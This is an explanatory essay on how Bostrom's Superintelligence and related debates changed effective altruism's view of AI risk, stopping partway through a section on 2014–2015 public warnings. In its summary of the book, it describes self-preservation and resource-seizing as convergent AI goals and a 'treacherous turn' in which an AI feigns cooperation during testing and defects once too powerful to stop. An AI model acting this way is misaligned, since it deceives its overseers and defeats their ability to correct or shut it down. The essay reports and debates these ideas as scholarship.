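# How Superintelligence and the 2015 Puerto Rico conference changed AI risk's standing in effective altruism

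## How did effective altruists regard AI risk before the summer of 2014?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a global catastrophe, through misuse or through systems that pursue the wrong goals. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and act on the best ways of doing good. In 2012 GiveWell, the movement's leading charity evaluator, declined to recommend the main charity working on AI risk. By 2016 the foundation that had grown out of GiveWell was calling the problem an outstanding philanthropic opportunity. Between those dates, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people, and AI researchers met in Puerto Rico in January 2015 to discuss where their field was heading.

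### The movement and its causes

*Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written by GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky for Open Philanthropy in 2016, dates the first prominent use of "effective altruism" to 2013, but the movement is older than that. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities whose work was proven and did a lot of good for the money. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, both became full-time organisations in 2012. GiveWell began to look beyond proven charities in September 2011, when it announced GiveWell Labs, which was open to any kind of giving and later became the Open Philanthropy Project.

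Two research groups did much of the thinking about AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, had argued since the 2000s that a sufficiently capable AI would be catastrophic unless its makers took great care over its goals. Its best-known writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom ran at Oxford from 2005 to 2024, studied existential risks, meaning risks that would end humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. MIRI was small, spending around $500,000 a year according to Karnofsky's (2011) notes of a February 2011 interview with its staff. The investor Peter Thiel alone had given $250,000 the year before.

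Effective altruists call problem areas that compete for the same money and careers, such as global poverty and AI risk, "causes". They compare causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how far extra effort would help). Suppose one disease kills 500,000 people a year and already attracts billions of dollars, while another kills 50,000, has almost no funders and can be treated with a cheap pill. The first disease is more important, but a donor with a million dollars may well save more lives by fighting the second.

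AI risk was hard to judge by these tests. If MIRI was right, the problem affected everyone alive and everyone who might live later, and hardly anybody was working on it. But this neglect could mean either that others had overlooked a good opportunity or that people who knew the field had looked and found nothing worth doing. Much of the argument before 2014 was about which explanation was right.

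In July 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, described the causes he had seen at a gathering of effective altruists. He sorted them into four focus areas, ordered roughly by size and visibility: poverty reduction, "meta" work such as recruiting and advising other altruists, the far future, and animal suffering. AI risk fell under the far future, as one of the existential risks, and had no category of its own. Advocates of far-future work reasoned that future people matter about as much as present ones and could be astronomically more numerous, so almost all the value at stake lies ahead. Some effective altruists, Karnofsky among them, argued that a person who accepted this premise might still do best by working on nearer goals like poverty. Muehlhauser had an obvious interest in presenting the far future as prominent, which makes his placing it third more believable.

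### Karnofsky's doubts, 2007 to 2011

Karnofsky's views matter because he influenced where a lot of money went and wrote down his reasons at the time. He first heard about AI risk in 2007, from people in MIRI's circle. As he recalled in the Open Philanthropy document, he found the topic fascinating and accepted much of the argument: extremely powerful AI seemed possible, it might transform society, and nothing guaranteed that its aims would match human values. He thought the issue deserved more serious attention than it was getting, but he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas and noticed that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them.

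In GiveWell's blog post *Singularity Summit* (June 2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He also wrote that MIRI was not a strong opportunity for a donor. He held both views throughout this period, and in January 2012 he confirmed under the same post that neither had changed.

Commenters on that post discussed an argument made by many of MIRI's supporters, that reducing existential risk is so valuable that even a minute chance of success makes MIRI the best charity. Karnofsky called this "Pascal's Mugging", a term from MIRI's own circle for a case in which someone demands your money and promises an outcome so vast that paying seems worthwhile however improbable the outcome is. The philosopher Nick Beckstead objected that small probabilities are not absurd in themselves. A voter in an American swing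 state has perhaps a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and it can still make sense to vote. By the same reasoning, an effort with a one in 10 million chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point lowers the risk by one in a billion on average. With seven billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving seven lives, not counting future generations.

Karnofsky replied that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had confidence in the figure. With MIRI, he had no sense of the probability, only that its story seemed very unlikely, and he thought it foolish to let the size of the potential benefit make up for that. When he raised the supporters' argument in the February 2011 interview, MIRI's staff told him they agreed with him.

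He raised an early version of his main worry in that interview. He told MIRI's staff that he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that an AI with the wrong goals was an existential risk. But he said that among people who ought to know better than he did, the famous ones mostly ignored MIRI's arguments, and the ones he knew personally tended to disagree in much the same way he did. He asked for patents, publications or commercial products as evidence that the team had unusual ability. MIRI's staff pointed him to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to MIRI's ideas, found none, and become a donor.

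Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) then debated the case by telephone and email between May and June. Karnofsky said that MIRI's work seemed a bit like trying to design Facebook before the internet, or even the computer, existed. He expected that by the time anyone could build the kind of machine MIRI feared, people working with narrower AI tools would have overtaken MIRI's work. This objection is about tractability and doesn't dispute the problem's importance. Tallinn granted the comparison, but he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and likened the situation to having a terminal disease, where one looks for a cure even if the moment for research is not ideal.

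In the same exchange, Karnofsky described an idea he later made central, an AI that would work like Google Maps. It would take the user's goal, predict and score the result of each possible action, and report the best action without carrying anything out. Tallinn answered that someone could make this AI dangerous by adding a trivial "master" program that kept asking it for the best next step and then took that step. He added that for MIRI's work to be worthless, this harmless kind of AI would have to come first, stay free of side effects, and never help to build a more dangerous kind. He gave that combination less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky did not accept Tallinn's wording of his position, though he allowed that it might be close enough. Each man thought the other's scenario depended on too many specific conditions.

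During the exchange, Karnofsky said he would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the substance, or if there was a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than he did.

### The critique of May 2012

By 2012 effective altruists were asking GiveWell about MIRI often enough that Karnofsky wrote a long public answer. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) begins by restating MIRI's argument that within 20 to 100 years someone may build a computer vastly more intelligent than people. According to the argument, this computer will probably pursue some goal, and it will be powerful enough to reshape the world to suit that goal. What humans value is a tiny subset of the possible goals, so a machine built without great care will pursue something else, with results close to extinction. MIRI concluded that somebody should work out in advance how to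 make such a machine "Friendly", meaning that its goals are in reasonable harmony with what people want. Later writers call this the value alignment problem.

Karnofsky had three objections. The first was that a "Friendly" machine would itself be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if MIRI had a formal argument that its design was safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. Cryptographers have had decades of practice, yet they still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to prove the wrong thing. MIRI proposed to stake everything on a theory with no chance to experiment first.

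Karnofsky's second objection was that MIRI overlooked the distinction between tools and agents. An agent, in his sense, calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then performs it. A tool makes the same calculation but shows the user the result instead of acting on it. He argued that nearly all existing software works as a tool or easily could, and that a tool has no motive to deceive anyone because it is not trying to bring anything about. People could use a very intelligent tool to study the safety of agents, which might make MIRI's theorising unnecessary. In his view, MIRI was steering people towards the more dangerous design by assuming that advanced AI must be an agent, so its work, if it had any effect, would raise the risk of extinction.

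His third objection was that MIRI's scenario depended on many separate assumptions, above all a sudden jump to general intelligence. He thought it more than 90% likely that the contrast between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Karnofsky also criticised MIRI itself, complaining that it had never clearly answered the obvious objections, had avoided tests of its own ability, and had claimed a special insight into rationality without achievements to match. Its staff seemed to spend much of their time on things other than AI. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080.

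In practice, all this came close to a verdict against AI risk as a cause, since MIRI and FHI were the two groups working on the problem most directly. But Karnofsky's stated view was narrower. He called reducing global catastrophic risks a relatively high-potential cause, put it on GiveWell Labs' agenda, and advised donors who cared about it to set money aside for some future organisation. He also conceded that he would have found MIRI's case strong if the only doubts had been the familiar ones, such as whether such AI was near or would really be so powerful.

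### What the silence of experts seemed to mean

Karnofsky gave one complaint only a few lines, in his critique's section on MIRI's competence, but it mattered more to him than that suggests. He argued that MIRI's claims had such enormous implications that an organisation arguing them well should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters usually pointed him to Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no statement from either that agreed with MIRI's specific views, and he gathered from their talks that both disagreed.

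The 2016 Open Philanthropy document gives Karnofsky's full reasoning. He had assumed that more important topics are more likely to have a community of recognised experts. If AI risk was as important as MIRI said, such experts should exist, and MIRI's staff did not appear to be among them. The most likely candidates were computer scientists, who were not endorsing the argument. He concluded that they probably had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to engage. His best guess at those counterarguments was the distinction between tools and agents, partly because friends in technical jobs often found it intuitive.

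So the two objections reinforced each other. The silence suggested that a good counterargument existed, and once Karnofsky had a candidate for it, the people who had stayed silent seemed better informed.

The weakness in this reasoning is that researchers who had never thought about MIRI's argument gave a donor no evidence about it, unlike those who had worked through it and rejected it. Karnofsky had some reason to suspect that researchers had not considered it. He told MIRI's staff in 2011 that the people best placed to work on these questions might be "more or less ignoring you", and Tallinn told him that the AI developers he spoke to were not necessarily aware of the problem. Tallinn also reported that Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, had told an Oxford conference that developers should listen to Yudkowsky, but this single secondhand remark did not change Karnofsky's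 mind.

The strong form of the inference, which appeals to hidden counterarguments, should also be dated with caution, because it comes from an account written four years later, after its author had reversed his view. The texts of 2011 and 2012 mostly make the milder complaint that MIRI had failed to persuade the right people. Still, his remarks in the February 2011 interview are close enough to the later version to make the recollection credible.

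### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered the tool argument in June 2012. He argued that someone has to understand what a very capable program will really do, and that this takes much the same expertise whether the program acts or only advises. He also thought a program that only advised was less safe than it sounded. If asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, it might truthfully tell you that you will soon die of it, having predicted that you would then kill yourself, which would end the disease at no cost. The instruction "just make suggestions" is simple in English, but someone still has to turn it into mathematics. He also denied that most software waits for human approval, citing cars that adjust their own stability control and trading programs that place orders faster than any person could check them.

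These examples seriously weaken Karnofsky's claim that the tool is the natural form for software to take. They are weaker evidence that people could not build a very intelligent tool if they chose to, which Yudkowsky did not quite claim. On incentives, Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams are careful enough to build only tools, the seventh may build an agent.

MIRI largely conceded the criticisms of how it was run. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* and in comments elsewhere, accepted many of them and listed fixes, including a donor database, a strategic plan and having several people watch the bank accounts. He said some of what had been missing came straight out of a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. He agreed that MIRI lacked impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them, though he noted that the leading AI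 textbook now gave several pages to AI risk. In response to the objection about tiny probabilities, MIRI held that the chance of a large effect was not tiny.

Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response, and Muehlhauser sent him 13,940. The response did not persuade him. In the later discussion, Karnofsky argued that the broader MIRI made its mission, the more impressive its team would have to be.

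Over the next two years MIRI kept its supporters and focused its work. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky planned to write up open problems while his colleagues looked for technical people to invite to workshops. Academic philosophers had also shown some interest. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on a single article about machines that design ever more intelligent machines. In January 2014, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky revisited some of the earlier arguments in *Conversation on existential risk* (2014). Karnofsky said he was interested in global catastrophes generally and did not treat existential risks as a separate class. GiveWell's staff began a brief investigation of AI risk that same month, the first step towards Karnofsky's later reversal. Among effective altruists, the cause had the support of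 a few committed donors and two research groups. Most AI researchers had neither endorsed the argument nor publicly answered it.

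## What does Superintelligence argue, and how did reviewers receive it?

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Amazon listed the British edition for 3 July, according to an email to a futurist mailing list (BillK, *Superintelligence*, 2014), and NetGalley's listing for book reviewers dated the American edition 3 September (*Superintelligence*, 2014).

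In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls from his own years at FHI that Bostrom began *Superintelligence* in 2009 as a book on existential risk in general, and that the chapter on AI kept growing until it took over the project. An early manuscript circulated at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011, more than a year before Karnofsky published his critique of MIRI. FHI then hired two technical researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, and a study group there discussed the book as Bostrom wrote it.

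In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) retells a fable from *Superintelligence*. Some sparrows go looking for an owl's egg, hoping to raise an owl that will help with their nests. One sparrow warns them to work out how to tame an owl first. The others ignore him, and Bostrom leaves the story unfinished.

### From human-level machines to superintelligence

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He surveys several ways to produce one: building an AI, copying a human brain into software, enhancing people genetically, connecting brains to computers, and linking people and machines in large networks. He expects AI to get furthest because engineers can copy software, edit it and give it more memory, and because transistors already switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. This step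 requires only that AI research will continue and that human ability is not close to a natural ceiling.

Bostrom gave human-level AI a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, but he allowed that it might come considerably sooner or much later, and he didn't assume that such machines were near. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Miles Brundage (2015), then a researcher at Arizona State University, complained that newspaper critics missed this. He wrote that they answered Bostrom by listing what AI couldn't yet do, when Bostrom's claim was that making such systems safe might take decades of work.

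Bostrom then discusses the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. A slow takeoff would give people time to pass laws and repair mistakes, but in a fast one they would have to rely on the precautions already in place. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not rule out a slow one.

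### The growth relation

His case for this rests on a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence* defines the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of progress requires. Because the relation is true by definition, it can't prove anything without an account of how the two quantities change as the system improves.

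At first people supply most of the effort. Bostrom calls the point where the system itself begins to supply most of it the "crossover". Past that point, write the system's intelligence as *I* and suppose that its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, so that power is *cI* for some constant *c*. If recalcitrance *R* stays constant, then

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*/*R*, so *I*(*t*) = *I*₀e^(*ct*/*R*).

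Intelligence then grows exponentially, like compound interest, and doubles every *R* ln 2 / *c*. If *c*/*R* is 0.5 per year, the doubling time is 0.693/0.5 ≈ 1.39 years, or about 17 months.

If each advance makes the next one harder, so that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence (*R* = *kI*), the two *I*s cancel and d*I*/d*t* = *c*/*k*, a constant. Progress then never speeds up, even though the machine puts more and more effort into improving itself. The table compares four assumptions, each starting from an intelligence of 1 and an initial improvement of 0.5 per year.

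| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Growth | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to *I* | Linear | 1.5 | 6 |
| Rises with the square root of *I* | Quadratic | 1.6 | 12 |
| Stays constant | Exponential | 1.6 | 148 |
| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | Hyperbolic | 2.0 | Infinite after 2 years |

The first three rows are almost identical after a year. After ten years, the exponential system is about 25 times as intelligent as the linear one.

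Bostrom used the bottom row as an illustration. He reasoned that computing capacity had doubled about every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which "entails recalcitrance declining as the inverse of system power" (quoted in *Summary*, a digest of a later critique). One of his trajectories reaches infinity after 18 months. He said his equations were only illustrative, and that the assumption behind them would fail as a machine approached the physical limits of information processing, if not before.

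Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance were mostly informal. A new human-level machine might quickly learn a great deal by reading the whole internet, or its owners could buy it much more hardware. Researchers might lack only one last insight, and then find it. Success would also attract money and talent, which would raise optimisation power before the machine contributed much of its own.

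Katja Grace examined this chapter for a weekly reading group in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) and found the case weak. She doubted that the easy gains would still be available, because an AI would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and its builders would have bought the hardware as soon as it was useful. She also thought Bostrom had given no sense of how far away the crossover was. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its employees spent 0.5% of their working time searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and Google's next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is far too weak to cause an explosion. An explosion would require a project to supply most of its own inputs, and projects rarely come close to that.

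Grace also looked for evidence that extra effort speeds up a technology. She chose renewable energy, where government funding rose sharply around 1980 after an oil crisis, and found surprisingly little connection between the funding and several measures of progress. She presented this single example as a first look. She concluded that Bostrom hadn't shown a fast takeoff to be likely, though she didn't rule one out.

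Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked out the case of linear growth and claimed that Bostrom had not mentioned rising recalcitrance. That is unfair, because Bostrom expected it for several other routes, such as improving intelligence through public health, and expected eventual diminishing returns for brain emulations too. Benthall's more original point is about prediction, a skill that any superintelligence would need. A machine can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. Beyond that it needs better data, which it can collect only as fast as events in the world unfold. This is a good argument against a machine becoming superintelligent by thinking in isolation. However, it gives little indication of how far above human ability those limits are, and a machine that can buy computers and run experiments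 isn't isolated. Benthall himself called the argument indecisive.

Even exponential growth may be undramatic if the rate is low. A post from CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, gives the example of a savings account paying 1% interest, which grows exponentially without ever making its owner unimaginably rich.

### One project ahead of the rest

Bostrom argues that if takeoff is fast, the first project to reach it may gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough "to achieve complete world domination". The argument depends on takeoff being short compared with the gap between the leading project and its rivals. A six-month lead matters a great deal if takeoff lasts a week, but if it lasts 20 years, rivals will pass through the same stages at nearly the same time and can copy, buy or steal what they lack. A project might still gain a decisive advantage in other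 ways, but not simply by getting there first.

In a July 2014 review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he thought its premise was false. He argued that "intelligence" is a name for having many good mental modules, each useful for different tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it". Many firms and laboratories contribute to this kind of innovation, and Hanson couldn't see how one project could improve vastly faster than the rest of the world combined.

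### Goals, tests and values

The rest of the argument concerns what a superintelligence would do. It doesn't use the growth relation at all.

According to the *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals, which doesn't determine what an agent's goals are. Brundage gives the example of a man as intelligent as Einstein whose only aim in life is to count blades of grass, which would be very odd but not contradictory. The thesis means only that nobody can rely on an intelligent agent to have good goals. It doesn't mean that an AI's goals will conflict with ours, although *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, a sceptical retrospective in Quillette, describes it roughly that way.

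*Convergent instrumental goals* are aims that help with almost any final goal. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources. An AI told to make paperclips can make more of them if nobody switches it off and if it controls more metal. An AI told to make exactly one million might still use up everything within reach to keep checking its count after it had made them. Bostrom has to assume here that the AI plans over long periods and pursues its goal without limit. A system that did a modest job and stopped would have much less reason to seize resources.

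Bostrom combines these points with the idea of a decisive advantage to reach his central warning that the first superintelligence will probably bring catastrophe unless someone chooses its goals with great care. He reasons that humans use resources it could use for something else and might try to stop it.

Bostrom argues that an AI's good behaviour in testing need not last. Suppose an AI has goals its makers would dislike and understands that they are watching. While it is weak, misbehaving would lead them to shut it down or change its goals, so its best plan is to cooperate. An AI with good goals would cooperate too, so the tests would not tell the two apart. When the first AI becomes too powerful to stop, it no longer has a reason to pretend. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". In 2012 Karnofsky had criticised MIRI for relying on theory where it could not experiment, and the treacherous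 turn is a reason to think that experiments might mislead as well. But the argument is strongest if takeoff is fast. If abilities grow slowly, some systems will probably try to deceive people before they are good at it, and people will catch them.

The remaining difficulty is choosing the goals. A superintelligence would do what people asked, which may be very different from what they wanted. Brundage quotes Armstrong's example of an AI told to keep people safe and happy, which might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Bostrom pointed out that a definition of any moral term must eventually "bottom out in the AI's programming language", and nobody knows how to define happiness or fairness that way. He considered letting the machine learn human values instead of having programmers write them down. He also considered building "oracles", which only answer questions and so resemble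 the tool Karnofsky had proposed. According to Brundage, Bostrom found most of the intuitively appealing approaches surprisingly dangerous and none of the better ones ready to use.

### What was new in the book

Nearly all of this would have been familiar to anyone who had followed MIRI. The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. Bostrom (2006) argued in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* that a superintelligence might become unstoppable and must therefore have "human-friendly motivations". Steve Omohundro wrote about the basic drives of AI systems in 2008, and Bostrom published his own paper on machine motivation in 2012. Bostrom took from Yudkowsky the idea that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on a scale that includes mice and superintelligences. The two influenced each other, and Ough describes them as correspondents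 from a 1990s online community who later wrote together.

Bostrom's main addition was a more systematic treatment. He compared the routes to superintelligence, classified takeoffs by speed, and examined how each proposed method of control could fail. He also wrote about competition between AI projects and proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

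The form changed much more. Brundage noted that before 2014 a reader had to piece the subject together from conference papers, edited collections and books by journalists. MIRI's own case was spread over many essays. Superintelligence covered the subject in one volume, written by an Oxford philosopher and published by a university press. The tone was different too. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that MIRI claimed a special insight into rationality, whereas Bostrom wrote in his preface that he expected to have made many mistakes, and Brundage called the book "highly tentative and caveated". MIRI saw that the book was useful and published a reading guide to it, which Grace's group followed.

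So a reader who changed their mind in 2014 was probably persuaded more by how the argument was presented, or by who else was taking it seriously, than by a new premise. This can be reasonable, because a complete and careful statement of an argument is easier to check than a scattered one, and an argument that survives checking deserves more confidence.

### The reviews

Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended the book, and the warmth of its reception surprised Karnofsky. The written reviews were more mixed.

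Brundage's review in the journal *Futures* was among the most favourable. He thought Bostrom had demolished what Bostrom called the "null hypothesis", the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously yet. He praised the treatment of expert opinion and the chapters on control, and thought much of this would be useful even if no single superintelligence ever came to dominate. He was unconvinced by the growth argument. He cited Hanson and Grace, as well as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that machines might hit a "wall" of rapidly growing complexity that also limits human intelligence. He found the chapters on society abstract. For instance, Bostrom recommended speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, but gave little help in telling them apart.

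Ben Goertzel, who builds AI systems, thought Bostrom was arguing in *Superintelligence* for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps even for restricting it to a small group of researchers with government approval (Goertzel 2015). That reading is hard to reconcile with Brundage's complaint that the book contained few concrete proposals.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote the most substantial hostile review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* later published. He called the book's opening chapters the best survey of their subject he had seen, but thought the rest had serious flaws, beginning with Bostrom's treatment of intelligence as a single quantity that can rise almost without limit. Davis accepted that Bostrom would call this a simplification, but argued that the case for a quick takeoff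 depended on it. He also doubted that more intelligence always brings more power, noting that elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule them. He wrote that running a program ten times faster only saves time, since the slower machine can eventually do everything the faster one can.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* answered that saving time is what should worry people. A machine that thinks like a human scientist but a million times faster would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI conceded that if a discovery needed a new particle accelerator, construction time would limit how quickly it could be made. It also said that Bostrom never claimed a superintelligence would be omnipotent, and that his argument did not need intelligence to be one number because one could restate it in terms of programming ability. This is fair, but it doesn't help with Grace's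 objection, because programming ability can have rising recalcitrance too.

Davis argued that teaching a machine ethics would be one of the easier problems in AI. He reasoned that a machine that can manipulate people must already understand what they consider moral, and he did not see why it would be hard to make it act on that understanding. He suggested listing admirable people, all dead so that the machine could not tamper with their opinions, and telling it to do nothing they would have seriously disapproved of. He also wanted an off switch that the machine could not reach.

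MIRI replied that a machine could understand human motives without sharing them, just as a person can understand a stranger's. Progress is also easier to measure in computer vision than in ethics, where people disagree about the answers and a machine can fail without being any less capable. MIRI's argument is stronger on this point, because Davis showed that the machine would probably have the knowledge but gave no method for making it act on it. Telling the machine to obey the list works only if it has a reason to obey instructions. His review was still useful to effective altruists. One of them, in *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, called it refreshing and said that the movement's concern with AI deserved more intelligent criticism.

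*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, by another reader within the movement, argues that Bostrom said far too little about what intelligence is. It adds that the book barely discusses some of the premises that connect its abstract argument to action, which effective altruists had been supplying for themselves. This gap matters for choosing causes, because someone can reject Brundage's "null hypothesis" that AI risk deserves no attention and still doubt that money spent on it in 2014 would achieve more than money spent on malaria. Bostrom made a case for the importance of AI risk but had less to offer on its tractability, which had been one of Karnofsky's main doubts in 2011.

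### Thorstad's criticism of the growth argument

The philosopher David Thorstad returned to the growth argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which *Philosophical Studies* published online in May 2024. He defines the hypothesis roughly as the claim that machines will improve themselves until, within months or years, they are many times more intelligent than any human. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence and that Bostrom and Chalmers didn't provide it.

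Riley Harris's summary of the paper for other effective altruists gives the reasons. Good ideas get harder to find. Engineers doubled the capacity of computer chips about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by one estimate they needed about 18 times as much research effort to keep up that pace by the end of the period. Progress in AI also depends on many components, and the slowest one can hold back the rest. Energy, money and physics impose limits too. Finally, intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains in performance.

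Thorstad also disputes Bostrom's 18-month illustration. Bostrom assumed that effort stayed roughly constant while computing power kept doubling, but effort in fact rose steeply.

He is right about the history, but correcting it weakens the book's argument less than it seems to. If computing capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew by a factor of about three million, and so did the amount added each year. If effort rose only 18-fold, recalcitrance (effort divided by the rate of improvement) still fell by a factor of more than 100,000. On those figures, a machine whose research effort grew in proportion to its computing capacity would still improve faster than exponentially.

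Thorstad's stronger point is that capacity isn't intelligence. If multiplying the transistors by a thousand adds only a fixed step in performance, each step takes far more transistors than the one before. But whether the steps are equal depends on how performance is measured. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical paper of August 2026, points out that chess ratings are logarithms of a player's underlying strength, so the same progress in computer chess is linear in rating points and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale measures how much more AI research a better system can do, which is what matters for takeoff.

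Commenters under Harris's summary raised the related objection that standard models of economic growth assume ideas get harder to find, yet still predict faster-than-exponential growth if AI can do most useful work and its output can pay for more AI. A defender of the paper replied that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, only one of several reasons for doubt that believers in the singularity had to overcome. The same commenter insisted that the paper was about machine intelligence, not the economy. Others noted that people were using "singularity" to mean different things. An economy that grows tenfold in a decade would be astonishing, but that wouldn't necessarily mean AI could overpower everyone.

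*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives an economic condition for an intelligence explosion. Let λ measure how much extra researchers add, after accounting for duplicated work, and let β measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do the research and each gain in efficiency allows more of them to run on the same computers, growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β. Diminishing returns therefore rule out an explosion only if they are strong enough.

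But the paper also makes Bostrom's most extreme curves harder to believe. Each round of improvement takes time, and a curve can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough. Designing a new chip-making technology may take decades, improving the training of a model takes months, and improving the software around a finished model can take seconds, but the quickest improvements affect only a small part of the process. The paper's more plausible path starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as machines take over, settles into a faster exponential and finally levels off. The argument is mathematical and doesn't measure how short the rounds can become. It also offers little comfort, because even without an explosion, AI that made research only ten times faster would bring a decade of progress each year.

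*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a philosopher's survey of these criticisms, reaches a similar conclusion. It calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. Together, these arguments count most against Bostrom's fast takeoff and leave open his moderate takeoff, which would take months or years.

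### The argument and present AI systems

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how AI systems now write code for new AI systems, run experiments to improve them and find better algorithms for the calculations they depend on. This supports Bostrom's premise that machines would contribute to their own improvement. But they took on this work gradually, and people were still doing part of it, so the crossover looks more like a long transition than a single moment. Grace was also right about the internet. Developers trained language models on enormous amounts of online text well before the models reached human level, so they had already obtained much of the gain that Bostrom imagined would come suddenly later.

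Developers have found a way round part of the problem of specifying values by training models on human judgements instead of writing definitions of good behaviour in code. Ough reports that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who both spent time at FHI, helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Every major language model now relies on it. Davis's expectation that machines would pick up human moral ideas has also held up well, since a chatbot can usually explain why people would object to a plan. MIRI's reply to him still applies, since a model trained this way could give answers people approve of because it has the goals its developers intended or because it has learned what its judges like to see.

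## Which public figures and AI researchers voiced concern, and who disagreed?

Between May 2014 and March 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the technology businessmen Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman warned publicly that advanced AI could be dangerous. None was an AI researcher. The most prominent AI researcher to agree was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's leading textbook. Several other researchers publicly disagreed. The people who voiced concern also differed in what they endorsed.

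| Date | Speaker | Occasion | What the speaker endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek | Newspaper article | More research on AI's risks and benefits |
| 17 June 2014 | Musk | CNBC interview | The general idea that AI could be dangerous |
| 3 August 2014 | Musk | Twitter | Bostrom's book, and great caution |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk | Talk at MIT | The idea that AI is probably the biggest existential threat, and some regulation |
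| November 2014 | Russell | Edge.org discussion | Work on the value alignment problem within AI research |
| 2 December 2014 | Hawking | BBC interview | The idea that full AI could end humanity |
| 28 January 2015 | Gates | Reddit question session | Concern about superintelligence some decades ahead |
| February and March 2015 | Altman | Two blog posts | Bostrom's book, regulation and safety research |

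### Warnings before the book

Two months before *Superintelligence* came out, the British newspaper the *Independent* published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They began with autonomous weapons and lost jobs, then argued that no law of physics prevents a machine from computing better than a brain, and that such a machine might repeatedly improve its own design. They likened the world's response to AI to hearing that aliens would arrive in a few decades and simply promising to leave the lights on. They asked for more research and did not say how likely a catastrophe was.

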